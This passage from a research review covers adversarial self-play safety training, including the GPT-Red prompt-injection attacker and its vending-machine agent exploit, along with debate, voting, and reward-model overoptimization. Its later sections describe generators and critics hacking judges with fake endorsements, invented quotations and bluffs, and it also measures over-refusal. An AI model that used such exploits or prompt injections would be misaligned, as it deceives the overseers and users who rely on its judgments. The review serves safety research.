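Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender responds safely to every possible prompt. Suppose it answered some prompt unsafely. An attacker that always sent that prompt would limit the defender's score to −1, and the equilibrium attacker must do at least as well. But the defender could then raise its score to at least 0 by refusing everything, so the two would not be at an equilibrium.

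The proof is correct but guarantees little about a trained model. "Safe" means whatever the reward model rates as safe, and the theorem does not show that training reaches an equilibrium. The attacker in the proof can choose any prompt, but a trained attacker uses only the prompts it has learned to write, so a defender can beat it every time and still be vulnerable to other attacks.

### A learning attacker or a fixed set of prompts?

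Liu and colleagues trained four models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and a fifth whose safety training had been removed. Each run lasted 200 steps and took a few hours on four GPUs. They also trained baseline defenders on fixed prompts. In the main comparison, both kinds of defender also learned from 30,000 of the starting model's answers to harmless prompts, to preserve conversational ability. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, answered harmfully.

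| Test prompts | Starting model | Fixed prompts | Self-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildJailbreak, adversarial | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| DAN (jailbreaks found online) | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| WildGuardTest, adversarial | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| HarmBench, adversarial | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| WildGuardTest, plain requests | 2.2% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

They report that self-play was 17.33% more robust than training on fixed prompts. This is the average relative improvement across 11 measures. More than half of it comes from the last row, where a drop from 0.3% to 0.0% counts as a 100% improvement. Without that row, the average is about 9%.

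The advantage also varies by model. The same calculation on their other published results gives about 9% for the smallest Qwen model, but roughly zero for the seven-billion-parameter Qwen and the ordinary Llama. With those two, self-play did better on the adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest but slightly worse on most other measures. The seed prompts also came from WildJailbreak, so the clearest gains may partly reflect similarity to the training data.

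This comparison does not clearly show whether the attacker has to keep learning. The fixed prompts were apparently plain requests that no attacker had rewritten, and self-play gave the defender 50% more training examples. A frozen attacker that rewrote the same prompts might have trained the defender just as well.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI tested frozen attackers directly while developing GPT-Red, which it trained on a much larger scale. In its July 15 announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI said that existing red-teaming methods do not scale and that its latest models had already saturated commonly used robustness tests. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) say in *GPT-Red* that the training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model.

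GPT-Red mainly attacks by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in something that another model reads, such as a web page or an email, to take control of it. A round of training works as follows:

1. The training program picks an ordinary task, one of several defenders and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the defender to leak private data.
2. The attacker writes text for one designated place in the material the defender will read. It can try out drafts on the defender before submitting a final version.
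3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, and these earn nothing.
4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place.
5. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and completing the original task.

The last condition prevents a defender from winning by abandoning its work. Both players are also strong reasoning models from the start, so neither is helpless in early training.

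In smaller test runs, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist its current approach and recovered when the attacker found a new one. Wallace and colleagues also matched attackers and defenders from different points in training (cross-play). Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every saved defender, which is good evidence that the attacker was accumulating skill rather than cycling through strategies that worked only against the current defender.

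They then compared three attackers by how robust each made a defender against prompt injections it had not trained on. The first was a frozen model with a prompt, the second was a frozen model that could also test its drafts on the defender, and the third learned alongside the defender. The defender improved fastest and became most robust when it trained against the third attacker.

This supports training the attacker, but both frozen attackers were unskilled. As with the frozen critics in debate, the experiments did not include a frozen copy of an already trained attacker. OpenAI came close to this condition when it trained its production model, GPT-5.6, on attacks generated by the finished GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 became very robust, so having a strong attacker may matter more than training both players at the same time. The final GPT-Red run is hard to classify as self-play because its defenders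 were past OpenAI models up to GPT-5.5, and it is unclear whether they kept learning.

### Giving the attacker a head start

Refusing a clumsy attack is much easier than inventing a good one, so when both players start from scratch, the defender tends to dominate. Nearly all the attacks then fail, which leaves both players with little to learn from. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim et al., June 2026), a Microsoft study, addressed this with more detailed rewards and by training the attacker first. The study used GRPO, although an earlier project had reported that GRPO was unstable for this kind of training.

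Instead of marking each attack as a success or failure, a judge model, GPT-4.1, gives the defender's response three scores from 0 to 10. These measure how well it serves the attacker's goal ($a$), how harmful it is ($c$) and how detailed it is ($d$):

$$\text{attack reward} = \frac{a\,(c+d)}{200}$$

A refusal has $a = 0$ and earns the attacker nothing. A response with scores of 8, 5 and 7 earns 0.48. The defender gets 1 minus the attacker's reward, and on harmless requests it earns a separate reward for helpfulness. A detailed response that serves the stated goal can score up to 0.5 even if it contains nothing harmful. This has the side effect of giving the defender some reason to refuse when a safe and useful answer was possible.

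The attacker also earns a reward for the quality of its prompt, which gives it something to learn from when every attack fails. But adding the two rewards directly can let prompt quality outweigh the attack's success, which matters more. Suppose attack X has an attack reward of 0.10 and a prompt reward of 0.5, while attack Y has 0 and 0.9. If the prompt reward has half the weight, X totals 0.35 and Y totals 0.45, so training would favour Y even though it earned no attack reward. Bullwinkel and colleagues normalise each reward within the group before adding them. In a group of two, the better attack gets +1 and the worse one −1 on each measure. With the prompt reward still at half weight, X totals +0.5 and Y totals −0.5, so training favours X.

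Before the two models trained together, the attacker trained alone against a frozen GPT-4.1. A 14-billion-parameter attacker's success rate with a single message rose from 23% to 79% on one set of harmful goals. Models that had only had their refusals removed reached 22.5% at best, because they would attempt attacks but had not learned how to carry them out.

The researchers then removed one component at a time and ran each version three times. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against the resulting defender, with the standard deviation across runs.

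| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 4.9% ± 1.2 | 21.8% ± 5.4 | 22.9% ± 5.8 |
| Rewards added without separate normalisation | 5.9% ± 5.0 | 30.4% ± 14.9 | 27.3% ± 4.3 |
| Players alternate every step instead of every ten | 6.0% ± 1.8 | 22.9% ± 6.6 | 28.2% ± 5.9 |
| Attacker not trained first | 7.1% ± 1.5 | 32.1% ± 16.9 | 29.4% ± 6.0 |

The full method did best throughout, but the ranking of the other versions is uncertain because there were only three runs and the results varied widely. The head start seems helpful but not essential. On WildJailbreak, attacks succeeded against the original model 85.9% of the time, so even a defender that faced an untrained attacker learned a lot.

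### Keeping the attacks varied

A defender that sees only one kind of attack may learn to resist only that kind. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic by the end of training, and only about 60% kept the intent of their seed prompts. Under self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks, and the attacks were 17.8% more diverse by a measure of similarity in meaning.

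However, more varied attacks did not always go with a more robust defender. Self-play without private reasoning produced the least varied attacks, but with Qwen2.5-14B its defender resisted attacks better than the main version's, though it also refused slightly more harmless requests.

In preliminary experiments at OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, even though the defender kept learning. Their attacker may have had more time to narrow its approach than Self-RedTeam's, which trained for 200 steps. Self-RedTeam also gave its attacker thousands of different seeds and rewarded it for staying close to them, which may have helped preserve variety.

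Their solution was to train one attacker against many defenders with different weaknesses. For example, three defenders might each be vulnerable to a different kind of attack, which works 80% of the time on that defender and 10% of the time on the other two. An attacker that always used the same kind would succeed in a third of its attempts. One that worked out which defender it was facing and chose the matching attack could succeed in 80%. With a single defender, the attacker could reach 80% using one kind of attack and would have no reason to learn the others. Extra defenders would not help if the same attack beat all of them, so Wallace and colleagues recommend defenders that are already robust in different ways. They trained an early attacker against nine frozen defenders and found that attacks that worked on one often failed on the rest.

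Bullwinkel and colleagues instead tried to make the attacker's wording less predictable. One technique raised a measure of diversity in meaning from 0.30 to 0.34 but lowered the attacker's success rate from 84% to 73%, and another had almost no effect. With both, the attacker mainly varied its phrasing and kept the same basic approach. The researchers suggest rewarding new strategies directly. They tested the techniques only against a frozen defender, so it is unclear whether the attacks would also have narrowed against a defender that was learning.

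### The cost in refusals and general ability

A defender can look robust because it has become too cautious. Liu and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B show how closely robustness and refusals are connected. The middle column gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered. The last column compares its answers on ordinary tasks with those of a stronger model.

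| Training | Successful attacks (WildJailbreak) | Harmless requests answered | Win rate in conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.5% | 98.4% | 24.7% |
| Fixed prompts, with ordinary examples | 25.9% | 94.1% | 22.6% |
| Self-play, with ordinary examples | 21.4% | 93.6% | 21.4% |
| Self-play, without ordinary examples | 14.0% | 85.2% | 17.7% |
| Self-play, without ordinary examples or private reasoning | 2.4% | 52.8% | 23.3% |

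The last defender was almost impossible to attack successfully, but it refused nearly half of the harmless requests. Adding ordinary examples reduced refusals but also made the defender somewhat less robust. The drawbacks were smaller with Qwen2.5-14B, which answered 99.2% of harmless requests before self-play with ordinary examples and 96.9% after. It also did slightly better in conversation.

Scores on a broad test of knowledge hardly changed for either model, but both became worse at following precise instructions about format and content. The share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction fell from 80.4% to 74.3% for Qwen2.5-14B and from 77.3% to 69.3% for Llama. Training on fixed prompts caused a similar loss, so the loss was not due to the adversary.

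Training against a stronger attacker can make a defender resist more attacks but answer fewer harmless requests. When Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced a 7-billion-parameter attacker with one twice as large, the share of successful attacks on WildJailbreak fell from 31.7% to 21.2%, but the share of harmless requests the defender answered also fell, from 95.6% to 88.8%. Each figure comes from a single run. The defender's general ability barely changed with either attacker.

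They also report far fewer needless refusals than Self-RedTeam on another test, but that comparison is unreliable. They took Self-RedTeam's score of 82.8% from a third paper, whereas Liu and colleagues report 96.0% for a model of the same size on the same test.

Wallace and colleagues say they measure over-refusal for GPT-5.6, but their main text gives no figure. A model that works with files and email might also ignore legitimate instructions in a document because they resemble an attack. The reward for completing the original task should discourage this, but without a published rate, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how well it worked.

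### Attacks not seen in training

Self-RedTeam's defenders also became more robust against automated attackers that adapt to their target. With Qwen2.5-14B, the success rate of one such attacker fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. Another, which spreads its attack over several messages, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. That test used only 50 harmful goals, so the difference is five goals. The defenders had trained on single messages, and little of what they learned seems to have carried over to longer conversations.

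Bullwinkel and colleagues' best defender also resisted familiar kinds of attack better than unfamiliar ones. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on HarmBench but 24% of the time on DAN. The researchers attribute this gap to the narrow range of attacks in training. They stopped training once the attacker's reward levelled off, because further training was likely to make the defender specialise even more in resisting the same few attacks.

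OpenAI's tests were broader. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a collection of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also left some datasets out of training, along with all of agentic coding, in which a model works with files and programs on its own. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best one. In scenarios from a public red-teaming competition, GPT-Red's new attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time. After correcting one grading error, the researchers found that GPT-5.6 had also resisted every attack that people had written for that competition.

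The human attacks are weaker evidence than the perfect score implies, because people wrote them for other models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6. Many of the remaining tests used GPT-Red, which had also supplied the training data, so they may miss weaknesses that a person or a differently trained model might find. Wallace and colleagues compare GPT-5.6 with earlier OpenAI models, which differ from it in many other ways, rather than with a GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. The improvement is large, but it is unclear from this comparison how much of it came from adversarial training.

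The attacker's skill carries over to new targets. GPT-Red found more successful attacks in the competition scenarios than the human participants had. It also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real system to sell an expensive item for $0.50 and to cancel another customer's order.

### How much depends on the scorer

Neither player addresses the scorer directly, but both can exploit its mistakes. A defender can earn reward for a harmful answer that the classifier fails to recognise. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave no reward to responses that switched from English to a language in another script, because switching was an easy way to evade the judge. An attacker can look for inputs that the scorer misjudges. Wallace and colleagues found that their attackers often exploited ambiguous cases, in which the defender behaved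 reasonably but the checking program recorded a violation. Training on such cases teaches the defender to avoid harmless behaviour.

Liu and colleagues make a fairly good case that their defenders did not simply learn to satisfy WildGuard. When tested with WildGuard, a defender trained with a different classifier did better on 8 of 11 safety measures than one trained with WildGuard itself. The defenders also improved against adaptive attackers in tests that used separate judges.

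They also point to tests that come with their own labels. But these labels only mark which prompts are harmful, so evaluators still need a way to tell whether a response is a refusal. Different classifiers may also make the same errors, particularly if they were trained on similar data. It would also help to have people read a sample of the responses that every classifier passed.

Scoring is more reliable when the forbidden outcome is a specific action. A program can check whether a model deleted a folder or sent a file to the wrong address, as in many of GPT-Red's tasks. The danger of a piece of advice depends on its content and on what the reader already knows, so a classifier has to judge it. OpenAI's strongest results are for prompt injection, and Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red has had less training on getting models to produce harmful content.

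## Training on discussions that seek agreement

In the debates and attacks described so far, the players have opposed rewards. Much of the research on "multi-agent debate" instead has models cooperate by showing each other their answers, revising them and voting. Du and colleagues introduced this procedure in 2023 and found that it improved accuracy on mathematics, strategy and factual questions without any training. It usually works as follows:

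1. Several copies of a model answer a question independently.
2. Each copy reads all the answers, including the reasoning behind them, and writes a new answer.
3. The copies repeat step 2 for a few rounds or until they agree.
4. The most common answer becomes the group's answer.

Developers can train models on such discussions in two main ways. They can reward a model for matching the group's final answer, which requires no answer key, or they can use problems with known answers and reward the models for revising correctly. In ACC-Debate (2024), an early example of training for cooperation, Estornell and colleagues jointly trained an actor to answer questions and a critic to comment on its answers. Srivastava, Bi and colleagues write in *Debate, Train, Evolve* (2025) that it achieved superior performance on reasoning tasks.

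Any gain from this training needs to be compared with two controls. The first is a simple vote over as many independent answers as the discussion produces, because a vote would also beat a single answer. The second is reinforcement learning on the same problems without discussion, since that usually also makes a model better at similar problems.

### Discussion compared with voting

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared discussion with voting on seven benchmarks, from arithmetic to medical questions, without training the models. They used five copies of a model and tried several arrangements, such as letting each copy read what all the others wrote or what only some of them wrote.

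| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One answer | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Best discussion (two rounds) | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote over five independent answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Voting was more accurate than discussion with both models, although two rounds of discussion take three times as many responses. With Qwen, the whole difference came from simple arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time and the best discussion only 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the two methods tied at about 73%. With Llama, voting led by about two points even when arithmetic was excluded. Longer discussions were mostly less accurate. When every copy of Qwen read all the others' responses, average accuracy fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five.

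### Why discussion may add nothing

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a simple model of belief. Each copy assigns a weight $\alpha_k$ to every possible answer $k$, and the probability that it gives this answer is the answer's share of the total weight:

$$P(k) = \frac{\alpha_k}{\sum_j \alpha_j}$$

When the copy reads the group's answers, it adds 1 to an answer's weight for each time that answer appears.

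Suppose each of five copies starts with a weight of 6 on the correct answer and 4 on a wrong one, so it is right 60% of the time. On average, three of the five answers it reads are correct, which raises its weights to 9 and 6 and leaves its chance of being right at 60%. If four answers are correct, the chance rises to 67%, and if only two are, it falls to 53%, but such changes cancel out on average. Choi and colleagues prove that each copy's belief in the correct answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value.

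Voting improves accuracy under the same assumptions. A majority of the five original answers is right 68.3% of the time. If the copies discuss the question for one round before voting, the figure drops to 67.5%, because they have all read the same answers and tend to move in the same direction. The discussion takes ten responses in total, while a vote over nine independent answers would be right 73% of the time.

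Voting helps here because the correct answer is the most likely one. If a wrong answer were more likely, a larger vote would make the group more reliably wrong. The martingale result also requires the answers a copy reads to be, on average, as likely to be right as its own, which may not hold when different models talk to each other. Most importantly, the copies treat each answer as a vote and ignore the argument for it, but a model that can find the mistake in another model's calculation does not have to do this.

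### When the models differ

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) studied discussions between different models, again without training them. Two models had to decide whether a response written by GPT-4 contained a mistake. The scores below are F2 scores, which combine the share of mistakes found with the share of reported mistakes that were real, and give more weight to the first. In each pair, the first model is GPT-4o mini, which scored 82.2 alone.

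| Second model | Second model alone | Discussion seeking consensus | Discussion sharing evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.7 | 85.0 | 86.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.1 | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| Mistral Small | 55.0 | 75.0 | 79.2 |

Seeking consensus helped when the two models were about equally good. When one was weaker, the stronger model often abandoned a correct judgment to reach agreement, and the pair did worse than the stronger model alone. When the models initially disagreed, which view prevailed depended little on which was right. The martingale result predicts much the same for copies of one model.

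In the last column, Chen and colleagues told each model to supply evidence the other had missed and concede the other's correct points, but did not ask them to agree. A judge model then decided. For GPT-4o mini and Llama, this beat a vote over repeated answers from both models, even when the vote used more model calls. So discussion can work better than voting when the participants know different things. But the method beat seeking consensus by only 0.6 to 2.6 points in repeated tests with four pairs of models.

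They also prove that sharing evidence is at least as good as seeking consensus, but the proof assumes that the models try to give the judge as much information about the truth as they can. Prompting the models to do this doesn't guarantee that they will. Training could reward it, but measuring how much a message helps the judge find the truth generally requires knowing the correct answer.

### Training a model to weigh conflicting answers

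*Learning from Self-Debate* extends the belief model by letting each copy assess the arguments it reads. This private critique adds its own weight to the answers. If the critique gives the correct answer more weight than that answer's current share, the copy's chance of being right rises on average:

$$p_{\text{new}} = p + \frac{\delta}{S}$$

Here $p$ is the current chance of being right, $\delta$ is the extra weight the critique gives to the correct answer, and $S$ is the total weight after the update. In the earlier example, each copy starts with a total weight of 10 and adds 5 for the answers it reads. Suppose the critique adds another 5, of which 4 go to the correct answer. A critique that only repeated the copy's current belief would give it 3, so $\delta$ is 1. Since $S$ is 20, the chance of being right rises from 60% to 65%.

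Later rounds help less because $S$ keeps growing. The copies also read increasingly similar text, so their answers become correlated and the final vote helps less. If the correlation between the answers of any two of five copies is 0.5, the five votes are equivalent to about 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 1.7 independent votes. Only an experiment can establish whether training makes $\delta$ positive.

The training method, Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning, has a model answer each problem eight times and selects two of the answers. The better version of the method selects the two most common. It then presents one to the model as its own earlier answer and the other as a different agent's. The model has to identify where they conflict, criticise the faulty steps and give a final answer, and it earns a reward if that answer is correct. The model learns from both its first answers and its final ones.

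The researchers trained three Qwen models and compared each with a copy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Model | Training | One answer | Vote over five answers | After one round of discussion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordinary | 30.8% | 32.8% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Self-debate | 32.3% | 34.1% | 35.8% |
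| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 51.1% | 52.8% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Self-debate | 52.4% | 54.2% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 52.7% | 54.2% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-debate | 56.3% | 56.7% | 61.6% |

After ordinary training, discussing the answers was hardly better than voting on them, as the martingale result predicts. After self-debate training, discussion added between 1.7 and 4.9 points. Copies of the 4-billion-parameter model corrected a wrong answer 9.4% of the time, up from 5.3% after ordinary training, and abandoned a correct one 2.2% of the time, down from 3.3%.

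Self-debate training takes more computation per step, but this does not seem to explain the result. A shorter self-debate run with the 4-billion-parameter model used less computation than ordinary training and still reached 55.8% after discussion. Its vote over five answers scored 51.8%, slightly below the ordinary model's, so in that run the training improved only the results after discussion.

The comparison with voting is less fair, because the discussion uses ten responses and the vote only five. The researchers did not test a vote over ten answers, but they did test votes over 32 answers per problem on three of the four sets and over 4 on the other. With these votes, the 8-billion-parameter model trained by self-debate reached 65.0%, more than it achieved through discussion, while the ordinary model reached only 58.0%. This shows that the training helps even when the model answers without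 discussion. It doesn't settle which method makes better use of the same computation, because neither vote size matches the discussion's ten responses.

### Rewarding critics for correcting mistakes

In *MADA-RL*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained separate generators and critics from a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. Three generators answer a problem, then three critics read all the answers and each gives its own answer. The group's score is the average accuracy of the critics' answers. To save computation, they left the original model unchanged and trained a small set of added weights for each of the six roles.

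A critic that copies a correct answer contributes little, so Pulici and colleagues wanted to reward critics for being right when the generators are wrong. They replaced the group mean in the critic's advantage with the generators' accuracy:

$$A = R - 2a$$

The reward $R$ is 2 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a small adjustment for length, and $a$ is the share of generators that were right. They call this a counterfactual advantage, since it compares the critic with what the generators achieved without it. Ignoring length, the possible values include:

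| Generators that were right | Critic is right | Critic is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | +2 | 0 |
| One of three | +1.33 | −0.67 |
| All three | 0 | −2 |

If one of the three generators solved the problem, a critic that also solves it gets 2 − 2 × ⅓ ≈ 1.33. If all three solved it, the critic gets 0 for a correct answer and −2 for a wrong one.

The formula probably just trains the critic to give correct answers, without the additional preference for correcting mistakes that it appears to add. In every row, a right answer is worth exactly 2 more than a wrong one. The generators have already answered when the critic responds, so the formula subtracts the same number from the reward for every possible response to a given prompt. In basic policy-gradient training, this can make updates more or less noisy, but it doesn't change their average direction.

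The results fit this reading. Across five mathematics benchmarks, accuracy rose to 41.9%, from 39.9% with the original model in all six roles. It reached 41.1% with critics trained using the standard advantage, and 41.3% when all six roles were filled by a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same dataset, also using a small set of added weights. Neither figure differed statistically significantly from 41.9%.

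Pulici and colleagues put more weight on how often the critics corrected the generators' consensus, which happened on 19.6% of questions with their method and 18.8% with the ordinarily trained model. This measure ignores cases where the critics turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not compare the discussion with a vote that uses the same amount of computation. The discussion uses about 34,000 tokens per question, which is enough to generate a fairly large number of answers for a vote.

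### Learning from the group's own consensus

Self-debate training and MADA-RL both use an answer key. Srivastava and colleagues tried to do without one by treating the group's final answer as correct. Three models discuss each problem, and a single model then trains by GRPO without taking part in a discussion. It earns 2 points for matching the group's answer, up to 0.5 for following the required format and up to 0.5 for brevity. After training, it answers alone, which saves the compute that a discussion of each question would use.

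They trained six models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows the models' average accuracy after one round of training.

| Benchmark | Original model | Three-model discussion | Trained model alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.8% | 83.0% | 83.8% |
| GSM-Plus (harder, adversarial problems) | 57.6% | 64.1% | 66.5% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 57.0% | 60.1% | 61.6% |
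| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 80.2% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.2% | 30.9% | 32.4% |

These gains are considerable for training without an answer key, and some carried over to other tasks. All six models trained only on GSM8K improved on GSM-Plus, and five improved on ARC-Challenge.

It is much less clear that the discussion caused the gains. The main comparisons include neither a model trained to match a simple majority vote nor one trained with the true answers. When all three models gave the same answer at the start, they skipped the discussion, but the problem still went into the training set. Leaving out these problems lowered accuracy on GSM-Plus by an average of 4.4 points across the three models tested. The drop partly reflects a smaller training set, but it means that answers reached without discussion were useful too. Some of the gains could also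 come from learning the required format.

### How a shared mistake becomes a lesson

The typical failure in these discussions is conformity. Srivastava and colleagues found that, under the standard procedure, models often gave up a correct answer for a confidently stated wrong one and preferred longer explanations whether or not these were valid. Their new prompt told each model to look for errors in its own reasoning, criticise two others, and give at least one new reasoning step if it changed its answer. On GSM-Plus, this reduced the rate of such conformity from 0.28 to 0.13.

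Training for discussion doesn't eliminate the problem. In an example from *Learning from Self-Debate*, five copies of a model trained by that method had to simplify (−k + 4) + (−2 + 3k), which equals 2k + 2. One copy reached this expression but then gave the coefficient of k, 2, as its final answer. Over the next two rounds, other copies began to treat "What is the coefficient of k?" as part of the question. At the start, wrong answers averaged about 7,100 tokens and correct ones about 2,200. The researchers suspect that the long wrong answers dominated what the copies read.

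When an answer key supplies the reward, such a mistake lowers the group's accuracy, but training penalises it. Training reinforces the mistake when the reward comes from the group's consensus. Suppose a model solves a problem in five of eight attempts, and the other three all give the same wrong answer. If the group has settled on the wrong answer, the wrong attempts earn 2 each and the correct ones earn 0, ignoring format and length. The mean is 0.75, so the wrong attempts get an advantage of +1.25 and the correct ones −0.75, before any division by the standard deviation. Training then pushes the model away from the correct answer, even though the model gave it in most attempts.

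A majority vote can also produce a wrong label, but only when a wrong answer is already the most common one. In a discussion, a group can switch to a wrong answer even if most of its members started with the correct one. Conformity makes such errors harder to notice because the final answers are unanimous, and unanimity would otherwise be a reason to trust them.

Srivastava and colleagues also repeated the process, putting the trained model back into the group and training on the new discussions. The second round raised the larger models' scores by at most 0.8 points and more often lowered them by 0.4 to 1.4. The smallest model lost 2.8 points on GSM-Plus but kept most of its first-round gain. The researchers attribute the losses to forgetting, and sampling less randomly reduced them. That explanation is plausible, but they do not report how many consensus answers were wrong in each round,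 so training on wrong answers could also have contributed.

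## How debaters exploit judges

A model that earns reward by matching a group's consensus can learn the group's mistakes. Debaters can also cause the mistakes that benefit them, because they get the same reward for persuading the judge with a misleading argument as with an informative one.

### Why a fixed judge becomes less reliable

In RLHF, the judge is usually a reward model, which learns from people's comparisons of pairs of responses and then scores new responses during training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimized against such scores for too long. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its score as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models to predict its preferences and optimized a language model against them.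 The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

For best-of-n sampling, the change in the true score followed the formula

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast the true score improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how much the reward model's errors reduce it. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, the true score would peak at a gain of 1 when $d$ is 2, which takes about 150 samples. With 60,000 samples the gain would be only 0.66, even though the reward model would give the chosen responses a higher score. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall in the true score.

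Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave better true scores. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) therefore studies how far to optimize against a reward model, given the number of comparisons it was trained on.

Random errors alone would not explain the fall in quality. If a judge's score were the true quality plus unrelated, well-behaved noise, choosing the highest score would select partly for quality and partly for luck. The real gain would be smaller than the apparent one, but quality would keep rising. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must have a different distribution or that another mechanism is at work. With debaters, the most obvious mechanism is that the judge has a weakness, such as trust in fake endorsements, which ordinary answers rarely trigger, and training makes answers that trigger it common.

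*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes an example with no opponent. A small Qwen model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers and learned from its verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. A frozen copy of the original model accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after. The answers had therefore become more convincing, and a more lenient judge could not fully explain the rise in acceptance.

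The gap between a judge's acceptance rate and the generator's accuracy cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong. A judge can overrate a generator with 20% accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, but one with 90% accuracy by only 10. Zhou kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning before it answered. When the model could reason, its accuracy was 76–88% before training, and the gap afterwards was only 9 to 13 points. Judge hacking can therefore distort a judge's ratings most on problems the generator usually gets wrong, where people also most need reliable supervision.

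### What an opponent can remove

A critic can correct a false acceptance only if it finds the mistake and the judge recognizes the objection as valid. The critic's reward, 1 − r, is as imperfect a measure of good criticism as r is of good answers, so optimizing it for long enough should also select for false objections that the judge believes.

Suppose that a judge without a critic accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. If a critic finds the real mistake in 75% of the wrong answers, and the judge recognizes 80% of those mistakes, the critic removes 60% of the false acceptances. In every other case, the critic has to bluff.

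| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No critic | 90% | 40% | 50 points |
| Critic whose bluffs never work | 90% | 16% | 74 points |
| Critic whose bluffs work 20% of the time | 72% | 13% | 59 points |
| Critic whose bluffs work 40% of the time | 54% | 10% | 44 points |

The training signal is stronger when the critic's real objections persuade the judge much more often than its bluffs do. Once about a third of the bluffs work, the judge tells right answers from wrong ones no better than it did without the critic. Training can improve both the critic's real objections and its bluffs, so whether it helps depends on which improves faster.

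Debaters can still exploit a judge who is told to punish lies. In the 2018 proposal, a debater caught in one false statement should lose. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, expect this rule to become more useful as debaters get stronger, but they also mention dishonest debaters who convince the judge that the honest one lied. A strict penalty for lying increases what a dishonest debater gains from that accusation.

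### Exploits and repairs compared

| Experiment | Who exploited the judge | What worked on the judge | Repair tried | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radhakrishnan, reading | Debater with the wrong answer | Conceding a point, then reversing | Training the judge alongside the debater | The trick stopped being a problem |
| Arnesen and colleagues, reading | Debater with the wrong answer | Repeating the answer, fake verdicts | Training the judge on human verdicts first | Neither trick worked |
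| Image debates with a frozen judge | Consultant | Unusual, misleading cells | A critic, or a partly random choice of cells | Both prevented most of the damage |
| Kenton and colleagues, RLAIF | Generator | Invented endorsements | A critic | The endorsements did not appear |
| Kenton and colleagues, debate | Critic | Long critiques | A word limit | The game stayed balanced, but the critic still bluffed |
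| Kenton and colleagues, weakened judge | Critic | Invented quotations | A rebuttal | Verdicts were more stable |
| Wells and colleagues | Critic | Harsh language, a late reversal | None | The judge rejected more correct answers |
| Zhou | Generator | Plausible wrong answers | A panel of judges | The panel accepted most of them |

Most of these exploits rely on presentation and work on almost any question, so training has many chances to reinforce them. This is mildly good news, because people can spot a fake verdict once they know to look for it. Zhou's case is more worrying because the wrong answers were shorter after training and contained ordinary arithmetic mistakes, with no obvious trick to ban.

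The exploits also tended to come from whichever player no one else could rebut. This was the generator when it had no opponent, and often the critic when there was one, because the critic spoke last. Adding a critic therefore moved some of the exploitation from the generator to the critic. It can still be worthwhile, but only while the judge continues to favour correct answers.

Researchers designed most of the repairs after seeing a particular failure. Zhou instead made the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the generator's, a repair that did not require guessing the trick in advance. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when the prompt only told it to recompute the answer. The same model could solve 93% of the problems itself, so it had been accepting mistakes that it was able to catch.

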